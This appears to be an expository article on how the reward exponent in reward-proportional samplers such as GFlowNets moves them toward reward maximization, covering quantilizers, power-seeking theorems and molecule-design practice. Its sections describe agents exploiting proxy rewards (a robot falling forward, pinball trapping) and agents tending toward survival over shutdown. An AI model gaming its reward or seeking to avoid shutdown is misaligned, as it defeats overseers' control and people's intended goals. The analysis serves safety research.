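# Temperature in reward-proportional sampling: how sharpening moves a sampler toward reward maximization

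## What it means to sample in proportion to reward, and what the exponent does

A reward-proportional sampler produces each possible output with probability proportional to that output's reward, a non-negative score. A reward maximizer, the more familiar design, always produces the highest-scoring output. A continuous range of samplers lies between the two, and an exponent applied to the reward determines where in that range a system falls. Researchers developed the best-known reward-proportional samplers for designing molecules. Others have since applied the idea to language models, and some think it could help make AI safer.

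Suppose three outputs have rewards 1, 2 and 4. The rewards add up to 7, so sampling in proportion to reward yields the outputs 14%, 29% and 57% of the time. Raising each reward to the fourth power before sampling changes the weights to 1, 16 and 256, and the shares to about 0.4%, 6% and 94%. The ranking stays the same, but the second-best output drops from more than a quarter of the draws to about one in seventeen.

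| Exponent β | Share of reward 1 | Share of reward 2 | Share of reward 4 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.33 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 93.8% | 3.87 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 3.99 |

The last column gives the average reward. At β = 1, this is the sum of the squared rewards divided by the sum of the rewards (here 21/7), a formula that *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) derives for samplers in general. Raising β never lowers the average, because its rate of change with β equals the covariance between R and log R, which rise together. Anyone whose results depend on the average reward therefore has a reason to raise β.

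### The general form and its limits

Written out in full, the probability of an output x is

p(x) = b(x) · R(x)^β / Z

Here R(x) is the reward and β is the exponent. The base distribution b gives the probability of each output before weighting by reward. It was uniform in the example; for a language model it is usually the pretrained model. Z is the sum of b(x) · R(x)^β over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Sharpening means raising β above 1, and tempering means changing β in either direction.

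The temperature is 1/β, so a low temperature means sharp, greedy sampling. The word comes from physics, as does the habit of writing the reward as an exponential, R = exp(r), where r is a score that may be negative. The formula then becomes p(x) ∝ b(x) · exp(β · r(x)). Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, leads to the same expression. A system that maximizes its total reward plus a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread out its choices are) ends up sampling in proportion to the exponential of a constant times the total reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* calls this constant a temperature, although it acts as the exponent β, and a larger value means sharper sampling. Such confusions are common, so a reader has to check whether a given paper uses "temperature" for β or for 1/β.

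To see why probability collects at the top, compare two outputs x and y. Z cancels, and the odds between them are

p(x) / p(y) = [b(x) / b(y)] · [R(x) / R(y)]^β

Each unit added to β multiplies the odds of x against y by the ratio of x's reward to y's. If x scores below the maximum and y scores at the maximum, that ratio is less than 1, and the odds of x shrink geometrically towards zero. With finitely many outputs, those with the top score therefore take all the probability as β goes to infinity. Two outputs with equal rewards keep the odds that the base distribution b gave them, whatever β is, so the limiting sampler divides its draws among tied winners in proportion to b. At β = 0, every positive reward becomes 1 and the sampler reproduces the base distribution.

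The exponent needed to get close to reward maximization depends on how many lower-reward outputs there are, so one that nearly maximizes reward with three outputs can fall well short with a thousand. For example, if the base is uniform, a thousand outputs have reward 2 and one has reward 4, the best output appears in 0.2% of draws at β = 1, 1.6% at β = 4, about half at β = 10 and 99.9% at β = 20.

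### Why β = 1 has no fixed meaning

For an arbitrary reward, how sharply plain proportionality (β = 1) samples depends on how somebody chose to write the reward down, so it isn't a neutral setting. Squaring R has the same effect as doubling β, so a developer who reports β = 1 could be sampling as sharply as another at β = 2. Multiplying R by a constant changes nothing, since the constant cancels against Z. Adding a constant flattens the distribution. For example, replacing rewards of 1, 2 and 4 with 11, 12 and 14 gives shares of 30%, 32% and 38%. In the exponential form, by contrast, adding a constant to r has no effect, while doubling r doubles the exponent.

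A sampler depends on the ratios between rewards, whereas a maximizer depends only on their ranking. The person who designs the score sets those ratios, often for reasons unrelated to caution. In *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, the 2021 paper on molecule design that began this line of work, Bengio, Jain and colleagues needed positive rewards for their method, so they shifted and rescaled their scores so that most fell between 0 and 10. Shifting the zero point also changes how strongly the sampler favours a good molecule over a mediocre one.

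*Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets* (2023), a paper on choosing efficient schedules for running computations, reports that finding fast schedules took a prohibitively large number of samples when the reward was set equal to the speedup. This natural scale is too flat, since a schedule that runs 1.2 times as fast as the baseline is only 9% more likely to be sampled than one that runs 1.1 times as fast.

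An important exception is a reward that is itself a probability, for which β = 1 has a definite meaning. Bengio, Malkin and Jain's tutorial on these samplers (2022) notes that when the reward is a prior probability multiplied by a likelihood (how well a hypothesis predicts the data), sampling in proportion to it gives the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with the same type of target. Its goal is to sample a language model's rare responses, such as those containing profanity, in the proportions in which the model itself would produce them. Raising those probabilities to a power above 1 would over-represent the most common forms of the behaviour and hide the unusual ones. In cases like these, any exponent other than 1 gives the wrong distribution, whereas with an arbitrary reward a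 larger exponent only makes the sampler greedier.

### GFlowNets

Z is easy to compute by hand for three outputs, but the space of molecules in the 2021 paper held up to 10^16 states, too many to list. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, avoids the need to list them. It is a neural network that builds an object step by step, and its training aims to make finished objects appear with probability R(x)/Z. In the 2022 tutorial's example, each step adds a Lego brick, the reward is higher for structures that look like boats, and the aim is to sample from all the boat-like structures rather than search for the most boat-like one. In the blog post *Generative Flow Networks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains the name by comparing probability to water that runs from an empty starting point through a network of half-built objects. The amount that drains out at each finished object equals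 its reward. At every half-built object, the GFlowNet picks the next step in proportion to the flow along it, and training penalizes any mismatch between inflow and outflow. If the two match everywhere, the total flow at the source is Z and the sampling is exactly proportional to reward.

The bookkeeping is needed because many building orders lead to the same object. A method that ignores this samples in proportion to n(x) · R(x), where n(x) is the number of orders that produce x, so it favors large molecules because there are more ways to assemble them. In effect, n(x) is an unintended base distribution. Ordinary entropy-regularized reinforcement learning has this flaw, but *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) restates an earlier result that shows how to remove it. With a fixed rule for stepping backwards from a finished object, and suitable rewards at each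 step, this kind of training becomes equivalent to GFlowNet training. Real training never balances the flows perfectly. In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between the actual and the intended distribution is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss, multiplied by a factor that grows where training seldom visited. If training skipped a region where the flows disagree, a small loss guarantees nothing. Across the 21 tasks of *PosteriorBench*, Xun and colleagues found that no method, including GFlowNet training, was both efficient and faithful to its target. A stated β therefore describes the distribution that training aims at, and the trained sampler may be some way off.

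A chemist might prefer proportional sampling to maximization because the score is only a proxy for how well a molecule would work as a drug. In the 2021 paper, a neural network predicted how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein. Such predictions substitute for laboratory tests on cells, which in turn substitute for clinical trials. Laboratories test candidates in large batches, but a policy that maximizes expected reward generates one molecule over and over. If the prediction for that molecule is wrong, the chemist learns very little from the batch. Bengio and colleagues argue that diversity matters most when the source of the scores is uncertain.

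Their experiments support this for diversity. Among the top thousand molecules, the average structural similarity between pairs (where 1 means identical by the measure used) was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular frameworks with scores above 8, against fewer than 100 for MARS, an established method that improves molecules through chains of small random changes. They also ran the sampler at β = 4, and the scores shifted upwards, as the formula predicts. Later work such as *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) obtains the same shift by changing β on a single trained network.

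### The safety hope

The predicted binding strength is an example of a proxy reward, a measured score that stands in for what people want and can be wrong about some outputs. An exploit is an output that the proxy scores highly although it is harmful or worthless. A toxic molecule that binds well would be one, and the 2021 proxy would not have penalized it because it measured only binding. The paper notes that realistic drug design would have to consider toxicity as well. If the exploit has the top score, a maximizer produces it every time, while a reward-proportional sampler produces it only some of the time. The safety hope is that a sampler that spreads its choices commits less to any single error in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI and names GFlowNets as a possible way to implement it, applies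 similar reasoning to beliefs, where continuing to consider every plausible explanation guards against confident mistakes.

Suppose that in the opening example the output with reward 4 is an exploit. The maximizer produces it in 100% of draws, the sampler at β = 1 in 57%, and the sampler at β = 4 in 94%. The safety margin is the expected harm from full maximization minus the expected harm at a given exponent. If each exploit does one unit of harm, the margin is 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 4. Even the larger margin gives little protection, since most draws are still exploits. Protection depends as much on the supply of acceptable outputs as on the temperature. With a thousand acceptable alternatives, each with reward 2, the exploit appears in 0.2% of draws at β = 1 and about half at β = 10.

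Spreading samples across options can also produce harmful ones that the reward correctly scored low. *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) describes lower-reward options as keeping a smaller but non-zero probability, in contrast to methods that return a single optimum. If the output with reward 1 is the dangerous one, plain proportionality produces it 14% of the time and a maximizer never does, so proportional sampling is less safe in this case. The hope that it is safer overall therefore depends on a judgement that the worst errors are among the highest-reward outputs, where strong optimization would find them. In drug design, a laboratory test also stands between the sampler and any patient, so a bad draw only wastes one place in a batch. Other applications may lack such a check, and where outputs take effect directly, every bad draw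 has consequences.

The safety margin depends on β staying low, and β is easy to change. How much of that margin is left at the exponents people choose in practice? Who sets the temperature: the developer, the user, or whoever wrote the reward function? And since a sharper sampler earns a higher average reward, does competition lead developers to raise β until the sampler is effectively a maximizer?

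## How the chance of a harmful output changes with the exponent

In the earlier examples, one output in three was an exploit, which a developer would soon notice. Rare exploits are harder to deal with. Suppose the base distribution gives 90% ordinary outputs with reward 1, 9.999% good outputs with reward 2 and 0.001% exploits with reward 4. At exponent β, the three groups have weights 0.9, 0.09999 · 2^β and 0.00001 · 4^β, which give the shares below. The last column shows the average value people get if an ordinary output is worth 1 to them, a good one 2 and an exploit 0.

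| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.999% | 0.001% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 18.2% | 0.004% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 36.0% | 63.9% | 0.10% | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 3.3% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 2.02 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 90.0% | 9.2% | 2.18 | 1.81 |
| 12 | 0.2% | 70.8% | 29.0% | 2.58 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 0.002% | 13.2% | 86.8% | 3.74 | 0.26 |
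| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 3.98 | 0.02 |

Up to about β = 8, sharpening mostly does what a developer would want by replacing ordinary outputs with good ones. The share of good outputs peaks at 94.3% near β = 8.2, after which exploits increasingly replace them. Between β = 8 and β = 10, the average reward rises from 2.02 to 2.18 while the true value falls from 1.92 to 1.81, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady progress. This mismatch matters most if developers compete on measured reward.

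The odds of an exploit against a good output start at 1 to 9,999 and double with each unit of β, because an exploit has twice the reward. The odds become even at β = 13.3. Making exploits ten times rarer raises this point only to 16.6, because just over three doublings make up a tenfold difference. Raising the exploits' reward from 4 to 8 has a larger effect, lowering the point to 6.6, because the odds then quadruple with each unit.

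The chance of at least one harmful output also grows with the number of draws. If a system acts on each of 100 independent draws, its chance of producing at least one exploit is 91% at β = 8, about 10% at β = 4 and 0.4% at β = 1.

### When sharpening raises harm and when it lowers it

An exact rule gives the direction of change for any set of outputs. Call the harmful set H. Its probability at exponent β is

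p(H) = [sum of b(x) · R(x)^β over x in H] / Z

The derivative of R^β with respect to β is R^β · log R. Differentiating the logarithm of the numerator therefore gives the average of log R within H, with each output weighted by its current probability. Differentiating log Z gives the same average over all outputs. Subtracting one from the other leaves

d log p(H) / dβ = E[log R | H] − E[log R]

As the exponent rises, the harmful set gains probability when its average log-reward is above the sampler's overall average and loses probability when it is below.

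This is easy to check in the example if we take logarithms to base 2, which makes the log-rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0 the average log-reward is 0.1. The exploits' log-reward is 1.9 higher, so their share grows at a rate of 1.9 doublings per unit of β. At β = 8 the average is close to 1, and the exploits' share doubles about once per unit. By β = 16 the average has reached 1.87, and the growth has almost stopped because the exploits already have most of the probability.

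The average log-reward rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of log R. A group of outputs that all have the same reward therefore gains share until the average exceeds the group's own log-reward, and loses share from then on. The share of good outputs peaks when the average reaches their log-reward of 1, which in this example happens when ordinary outputs and exploits each have a 2.8% share.

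Sharpening therefore reduces harm from outputs that score low, such as a molecule that doesn't bind or a program that doesn't run. If every harmful output were ordinary, raising β from 1 to 8 would cut the harm by a factor of about 25.

The chance of a harmful output can fall and then rise as the exponent increases if some harmful outputs have low reward and others have high reward. Suppose that one ordinary output in a hundred is a harmful blunder, and that the exploits are also harmful. The harmful share of draws is 0.90% at β = 0 and falls to 0.45% near β = 4.5 as the blunders disappear. It then rises, passing its starting level at about β = 6.5 and reaching 2.4% at β = 8. A developer who tested only exponents from 0 to 4 would find that every increase made the sampler safer, and would have no warning that larger exponents make it more harmful.

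Harm from exploits can also fall at high exponents if legitimate outputs earn a higher reward. Suppose we add a group of excellent outputs with reward 5, as rare as the exploits, and take their 0.001% from the good group. The exploits' share now peaks at just under 6% between β = 11 and β = 12, then drops to about 1% at β = 20, where the excellent outputs make up nearly 99% of draws. Whether extreme sharpening is dangerous therefore depends on which outputs have the highest rewards. Developers know least about these outputs because the base distribution seldom produces them.

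### A bound on the harm

Since Z is the average of R^β under the base distribution, written E_b[R^β], the density ratio of an output is

p(x) / b(x) = R(x)^β / E_b[R^β]

It is largest for the outputs with the highest reward, Rmax. Let h(x) be the harm that output x does, with h never negative. Replacing each output's density ratio with the largest one can only increase the total, so

expected harm at β ≤ (Rmax^β / E_b[R^β]) × expected harm under the base distribution

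At β = 8 in the worked example, Rmax^β is 65,536 and the base average is 27.15, so the factor is about 2,414. Multiplying the base rate of 0.001% by this factor gives 2.4%, which is the exploits' actual share. The bound is tight here because all the harm comes from outputs with the maximum reward. If the harmful blunders were included, the bound would exceed 100% and be useless, while the true figure is 2.4%.

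The factor grows with β until the sampler becomes a maximizer. It then equals one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring outputs, or 100,000 in this case. The factor is only 3.6 at β = 1 and 102 at β = 4, so a low exponent protects against harmful outputs if the base distribution is already safe. If the base distribution produced harmful outputs in 1% of draws, a factor of 102 would not limit the chance of harm, because 102 times 1% is more than 100%.

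A developer would also have trouble measuring the factor. If they drew a thousand outputs from the base distribution, there would be a 99% chance that none was an exploit. The highest reward in the sample would then be 2, and the estimated factor at β = 8 would be about 10, roughly 1/250 of its true value. The estimate is too low because both Rmax and the average of R^β depend on outputs missing from the sample.

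### Quantilizers, which fix the limit in advance

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a sampler with a built-in limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as drawing at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. Ranking by utility then makes useful results more likely, while the base keeps the system close to ordinary behaviour.

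Carey (2019) defines quantilization exactly in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* A quantilizer ranks outputs by reward and sets a cutoff using a fraction q between 0 and 1. It divides the base probability of every output above the cutoff by q, gives outputs below the cutoff zero probability, and splits the remaining probability among outputs exactly at the cutoff. No output is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

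In the worked example, good outputs and exploits together make up exactly 10% of the base, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws only from those two groups.

| Sampler | Good | Exploits | Average reward | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 63.9% | 0.10% | 1.64 | 102 |
| β = 8 | 94.3% | 2.4% | 2.02 | 2,414 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.00 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.10% | 2.00 | 100 |
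| Best of 44 draws | 99.0% | 0.04% | 1.99 | 44 |

The sampler at β = 4 and the quantilizer at q = 0.01 produce exploits equally often, but the quantilizer has a higher average reward, 2.00 compared with 1.64. At β = 4, an exploit is 102 times more likely than under the base, while a good output is only 6.4 times more likely. This is because tempering increases the probability of the highest-scoring outputs most, and the exploits are among them. A quantilizer increases the probability of every output above the cutoff by the same factor.

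Taylor proved that this advantage is general. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that once the largest allowed density ratio is fixed, no other strategy gets more expected utility than quantilizing. The largest ratio is the right quantity to limit if nobody knows where the errors are, because an adversary who could choose which outputs are secretly harmful would put all the harm on the output whose probability had risen by the largest factor. The post adds that mixing imitation into the objective does not give the same protection. An agent that picks the single action with the best combined score for reward and typicality can still choose one whose hidden loss is arbitrarily large.

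A quantilizer's limit is also known before anyone writes the reward, because 1/q depends only on q. A tempered sampler's factor depends on both β and the reward values. If the exploits had reward 8 instead of 4, the sampler at β = 8 would produce them in 86% of draws instead of 2.4%, and the factor would rise from about 2,400 to 86,000. The quantilizer would still produce them in 0.01% of draws, because it uses only the ranking. This difference matters most when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs score far too high.

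Capping the reward can turn one of the two designs into the other. Suppose the developer caps rewards at 2, so that exploits score the same as good outputs. As β increases without limit, the sampler approaches drawing from the top 10% of outputs in their base proportions, which is exactly what the quantilizer with q = 0.1 does. Exploits make up at most 0.01% of draws at any exponent. However, the developer has to set the cap at the right level, and the sampler can no longer favor excellent outputs over good ones.

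A quantilizer also gives up that ability. When the example includes excellent outputs with reward 5, the sampler at β = 20 produces them in nearly 99% of draws. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 produces them in 0.01%, as often as it produces exploits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this tradeoff is unavoidable. A language model prompted to describe what a good person would do could serve as the base, but returning only its best answers moves away from the behaviour that made the base trustworthy. The post also considers that a rare, high-scoring answer might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI.

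The post also gives a reason to doubt that quantilizing is worth the extra computation. The simple way to build an approximate quantilizer is to draw many outputs and return the best one. With n draws, no output becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw, so the best of 44 does very well in the table, but it takes 44 times the computation. Selecting one output in a hundred provides less than seven bits of optimization (seven halvings of the set of candidates), and a developer might gain more by using the same computation for a larger model. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that optimize without any trusted base, and that they suit tasks where mild filtering is enough. On that view, whether quantilizing is worthwhile depends on how far above ordinary behaviour a task requires the system to go.

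### Conditions and experiments

The 1/q guarantee depends on an assumption about hidden value. Carey splits the true value of an action into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The designer's demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average reward minus k/q. In the worked example, each exploit hides a loss of 4, so k is 0.00004. For q = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum average true value is 1.9998, which is also the quantilizer's actual average.

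A quantilizer's guarantee disappears if hidden benefits and hidden losses can both be arbitrarily large. Large hidden benefits among the low-scoring demonstrations could then offset large hidden losses among the high-scoring ones and keep the average acceptable, but a quantilizer would discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. If the hidden losses are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee. The bound for tempered samplers has the same weakness because it also requires that harm never be negative.

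*When to use quantilization* treats the doubly unlimited case as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, where actions can have far-reaching effects that no designer foresaw. It leaves open whether the case also fits narrower tasks until there are experiments.

Carey ran small experiments with quantilizers on three simulated tasks, which he changed so that the reward given to the agent was only a proxy for performance. In a driving task, the proxy was how far to the right the car was. In a task with a hopping robot, it was how far the robot leaned forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean and fall over. In video pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which an agent could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward subtracted a penalty for doing so. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

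In all three tasks, the agents trained to maximize the proxy scored well on it but badly on true performance, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The guarantee was therefore a poor predictor of how the methods ranked in practice, perhaps because the networks had only a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations and learned the intended distribution imperfectly.

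According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers depend strongly on the choice of base distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition can weaken the limit because the density ratios multiply. If an agent makes ten independent choices with q = 0.1, each choice can become up to 10 times likelier than under the base, so a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10^10 times likelier. A tempered sampler's factors multiply in the same way. A limit on each step is therefore much weaker than the same limit on a whole plan.

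### Samplers that choose among future options

Not every harmful output is a scoring error like the one in the worked example. Some systems take actions that open or close later options, and a long-standing worry is that an agent with almost any goal would find it useful to keep running and gain resources. If this worry applied only to maximizers, raising the temperature would be a remedy.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that a version of this applies much more widely. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost kills the player if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. Assigning utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in every possible order gives six utility functions. A maximizer goes left under the two functions that give death the highest utility, and right under the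 other four. More of the functions lead it right because survival leads to two outcomes and death is only one.

The same count holds for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which is a reward-proportional sampler with a uniform base and weights exp(u/T), where u is an outcome's utility and T is the temperature. The table's middle column gives Turner and Tadepalli's results for T = 1, and the last column applies the same formula at T = 20.

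| Utility of death (two orderings each) | Chance of survival at T = 1 | Chance of survival at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 67% |
| 0 | over 99.9% | 75% |

At T = 1, four of the six utility functions favour survival, as with the maximizer. The agent is already nearly a maximizer at this temperature, because a gap of 5 in utility makes one outcome 148 times as likely as another. At T = 20, all six favour survival. The average chance of survival over the six is two thirds at every temperature, because each outcome has each utility equally often. Raising the temperature only makes the chance of survival more similar across the utility functions.

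The proof swaps the utilities of outcomes. For any utility function under which the agent is likelier to die than to survive, exchanging the utility of death with that of the cherry gives a function under which the agent prefers survival. Exchanging it with the apple's gives another. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal in this way redirects its choices. A larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller one if suitable swaps map the smaller set onto n parts of the larger. In that case, at least n times as many of the rearranged utility functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

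The theorem covers maximizers and minimizers of utility, agents that take the best of several random options, and quantilizers with a uniform base. Even an agent that picks outcomes at random "tends" to survive in this sense, since two of the three outcomes involve survival. An agent can therefore have this tendency without a strong drive to survive.

These results also depend on the uniform base. Suppose the base distribution instead gives death 99.8% and each fruit only 0.1%. A developer might choose such a base if the analogue of death were an agent accepting shutdown. At β = 0.5, none of the six utility functions makes survival more likely than death. At β = 1 two of them do, and at β = 2 the count is back to four. A cautious base can thus suppress the tendency toward survival at low exponents, but sharpening restores it. MIRI makes a similar argument for quantilizers: a quantilizer is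 less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. For an agent of this kind, safety depends on both the temperature and the base distribution, and a high temperature with a uniform base doesn't make the agent safer.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss training, and speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more prone to produce agents that keep their options open. One example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects treasure. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room whatever reward it receives for items, so changing its reward cannot redirect it to other rooms. Go-Explore, which explores far better, can probably reach many more combinations of items, and most of those require leaving the first room.

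### What the counting argument leaves out

The theorem counts possible utility functions, but developers don't choose goals at random, so the count doesn't give the probability that training will produce any of them. If training reliably selected from the minority of goals that favour shutdown, the count would be irrelevant. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They exclude agents whose goals match human interests and agents that nobody can retarget, and they are less concerned about retargetability over immediate actions than over final outcomes. They also note that a trained system may not pursue its training reward at all. In that case, a utility function may describe its behaviour poorly.

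In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if power would help an agent achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Among the formal results, he mainly criticizes the earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, and he expects many of his criticisms to apply to its extensions, including the one by Turner and Tadepalli.

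The Pac-Man example illustrates Thorstad's point about degree. Surviving in the game harms nobody, and the utility function covers only three outcomes. Counting the outcomes an agent favours doesn't show how much harm it would accept to reach them. A defender could reply that those harms belong in the utility function, and that most rearrangements of the utilities would still favour the larger set of options. But rearranging them would then assign the value of human welfare to arbitrary outcomes, which is the kind of goal Thorstad doubts developers will produce.

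Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that advanced systems need not have crude goals that ignore everything their designers failed to mention. But a single refusal in conversation is a draw from the model's usual range of answers, so it is weak evidence of how the model would behave under sharpening. In the worked example, a sampler that produces one exploit in 27,500 draws at β = 1 produces almost only exploits at β = 20.

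## Molecule and sequence design: why practitioners raise the exponent

Chemists want a sampler to produce molecules worth testing, but such molecules are rare. Suppose a million candidates have reward 1, a hundred have reward 10, and the base distribution is uniform. At β = 1, the sampler is ten times as likely to draw a given reward-10 candidate as a given reward-1 candidate, but only about one draw in a thousand has reward 10.

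| β | Total weight of the million | Total weight of the hundred | Share of draws that are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 99.99% |

Suppose mediocre candidates outnumber excellent ones by 10,000 to 1, and each excellent candidate has ten times the reward of a mediocre one. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of drawing an excellent candidate by 10, so the odds are even at β = 4. Real rewards usually lie closer together, so the exponent must be larger. Bengio and colleagues trained their 2021 binding predictor on 300,000 molecules, of which only 233 scored above 8 on a scale where most scores fell between 0 and 10. If those 233 all scored 8 and the rest all scored 6, a sampler would draw equally from the two groups at about β = 25. Even this dataset had more good molecules than random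 sampling would produce, because a fifth of it came from earlier runs of reinforcement learning agents.

The rarity of high-reward objects also slows training, since a GFlowNet learns largely from objects it has built itself. In *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe early training as nearly uniform exploration, with most attempts ending in low-reward regions. With limited training, the sampler then produces the best objects less often than proportionality requires. One of their tasks is to design 14-letter RNA strings, with 268 million possible strings and 1,590 modes, or distinct high-reward peaks. Training used about 160,000 strings, less than 0.1% of the total.

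### Exponents in published work

The usual remedy is an exponent above 1. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) uses the exponent to focus sampling on high-reward regions. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) gives settings for RGFN, SynFlowNet and RxnFlow, three systems that assemble molecules through known chemical reactions so that a laboratory could make them. Their targets are the enzymes GSK3β and JNK3 and the protein from the 2021 paper, soluble epoxide hydrolase (sEH), which plays a role in heart and respiratory disease. Yu and colleagues reused the 2021 predictor of sEH binding, as did Chen, Drapeau and colleagues in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026).

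In the table, a dash means that the list of settings gives no scale or reason.

| Task | Source | Reward range | Exponent β | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sEH binding | Bengio and colleagues | Mostly 0 to 10 | 1 and 4 | To check that a higher β shifts samples towards high rewards |
| sEH binding | Chen and colleagues | 2021 predictor | 4 | – |
| sEH binding | Yu and colleagues | 2021 predictor | 8 | To make the sampler greedier |
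| Small molecules | *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* | Rescaled | 1 (built from atoms), 16 (built from fragments) | To focus on high-reward regions |
| Synthesizable molecules, sEH | *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* | – | 8 (RGFN), 32 or 64 (SynFlowNet), 16 to 64 (RxnFlow) | Search over settings for SynFlowNet |
| Synthesizable molecules, GSK3β and JNK3 | *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* | – | 48 (RGFN), 16 or 32 (SynFlowNet), 16 to 48 (RxnFlow) | Search over settings for SynFlowNet |
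| RNA binding | Yu and colleagues | – | 20 | To make the sampler greedier |
| 120-bit strings (synthetic test) | Yu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 2 | – |

Exponents on different reward scales cannot be compared, so the table's values, from 1 in 2021 to 64 in 2025, cannot be read as an escalation. Suppose two molecules score 8 and 6, and a developer subtracts 4 from every score. The ratio between them rises from 1.33 to 2, and β = 8 on the new scale favours the better molecule about as strongly as β = 19 did on the old one. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) rescales the sEH prediction so that most values lie between 0 and 1. If that shifts the zero point, β = 8 has a different effect there than in a paper that uses the original scale for the same protein.

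The same problem is more extreme for the bit strings, whose reward is the exponential of minus the distance to the nearest target string. At β = 1, a string ten errors away is already 22,000 times less likely than a perfect one. An exponent of 2 on this reward can produce a sharper distribution than an exponent of 32 on a binding score.

The three papers that share the 2021 predictor are the closest to directly comparable. Their exponents rose modestly, from 1 and 4 in 2021 to 4 and 8 in 2026. The table gives firmer evidence that practitioners choose exponents above 1, since every setting is above 1 except the 2021 baseline and the atom-built molecules.

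### What happened when researchers varied β

Yu and colleagues compared several values of the exponent β on three RNA tasks. On the first, every setting found more than 100 modes, but β = 1 did clearly worse than the others. β = 20 found the most modes and had by far the highest average reward. The second task was harder, and all settings found fewer modes, but β = 20 again led on every measure. On the third and hardest task, β = 10 did best overall. The average reward was still higher at β = 20, but the results were unstable. Yu and colleagues suggest that with such a large exponent the sampler undersamples mid-reward strings and risks collapsing onto a few strings.

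In the first task, the thousand best strings were about equally good at every exponent, which weakens the case for sharpening. A higher β improved the typical draw far more than the best ones. If scoring many candidates is practical, as assumed in these experiments, a developer can draw a large sample and keep only the top scorers. This filtering is itself a form of sharpening, so the molecules a laboratory finally receives may be more strongly selected than β alone would indicate.

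β may not be the only cause of the instability on the third task. Yu and colleagues ran the comparison with their own training method, which repeatedly restricts the sampler to a promising subset of building blocks. They attribute a slight instability in their main results on that task to averaging over only ten rounds, including some where the method tried poor subsets.

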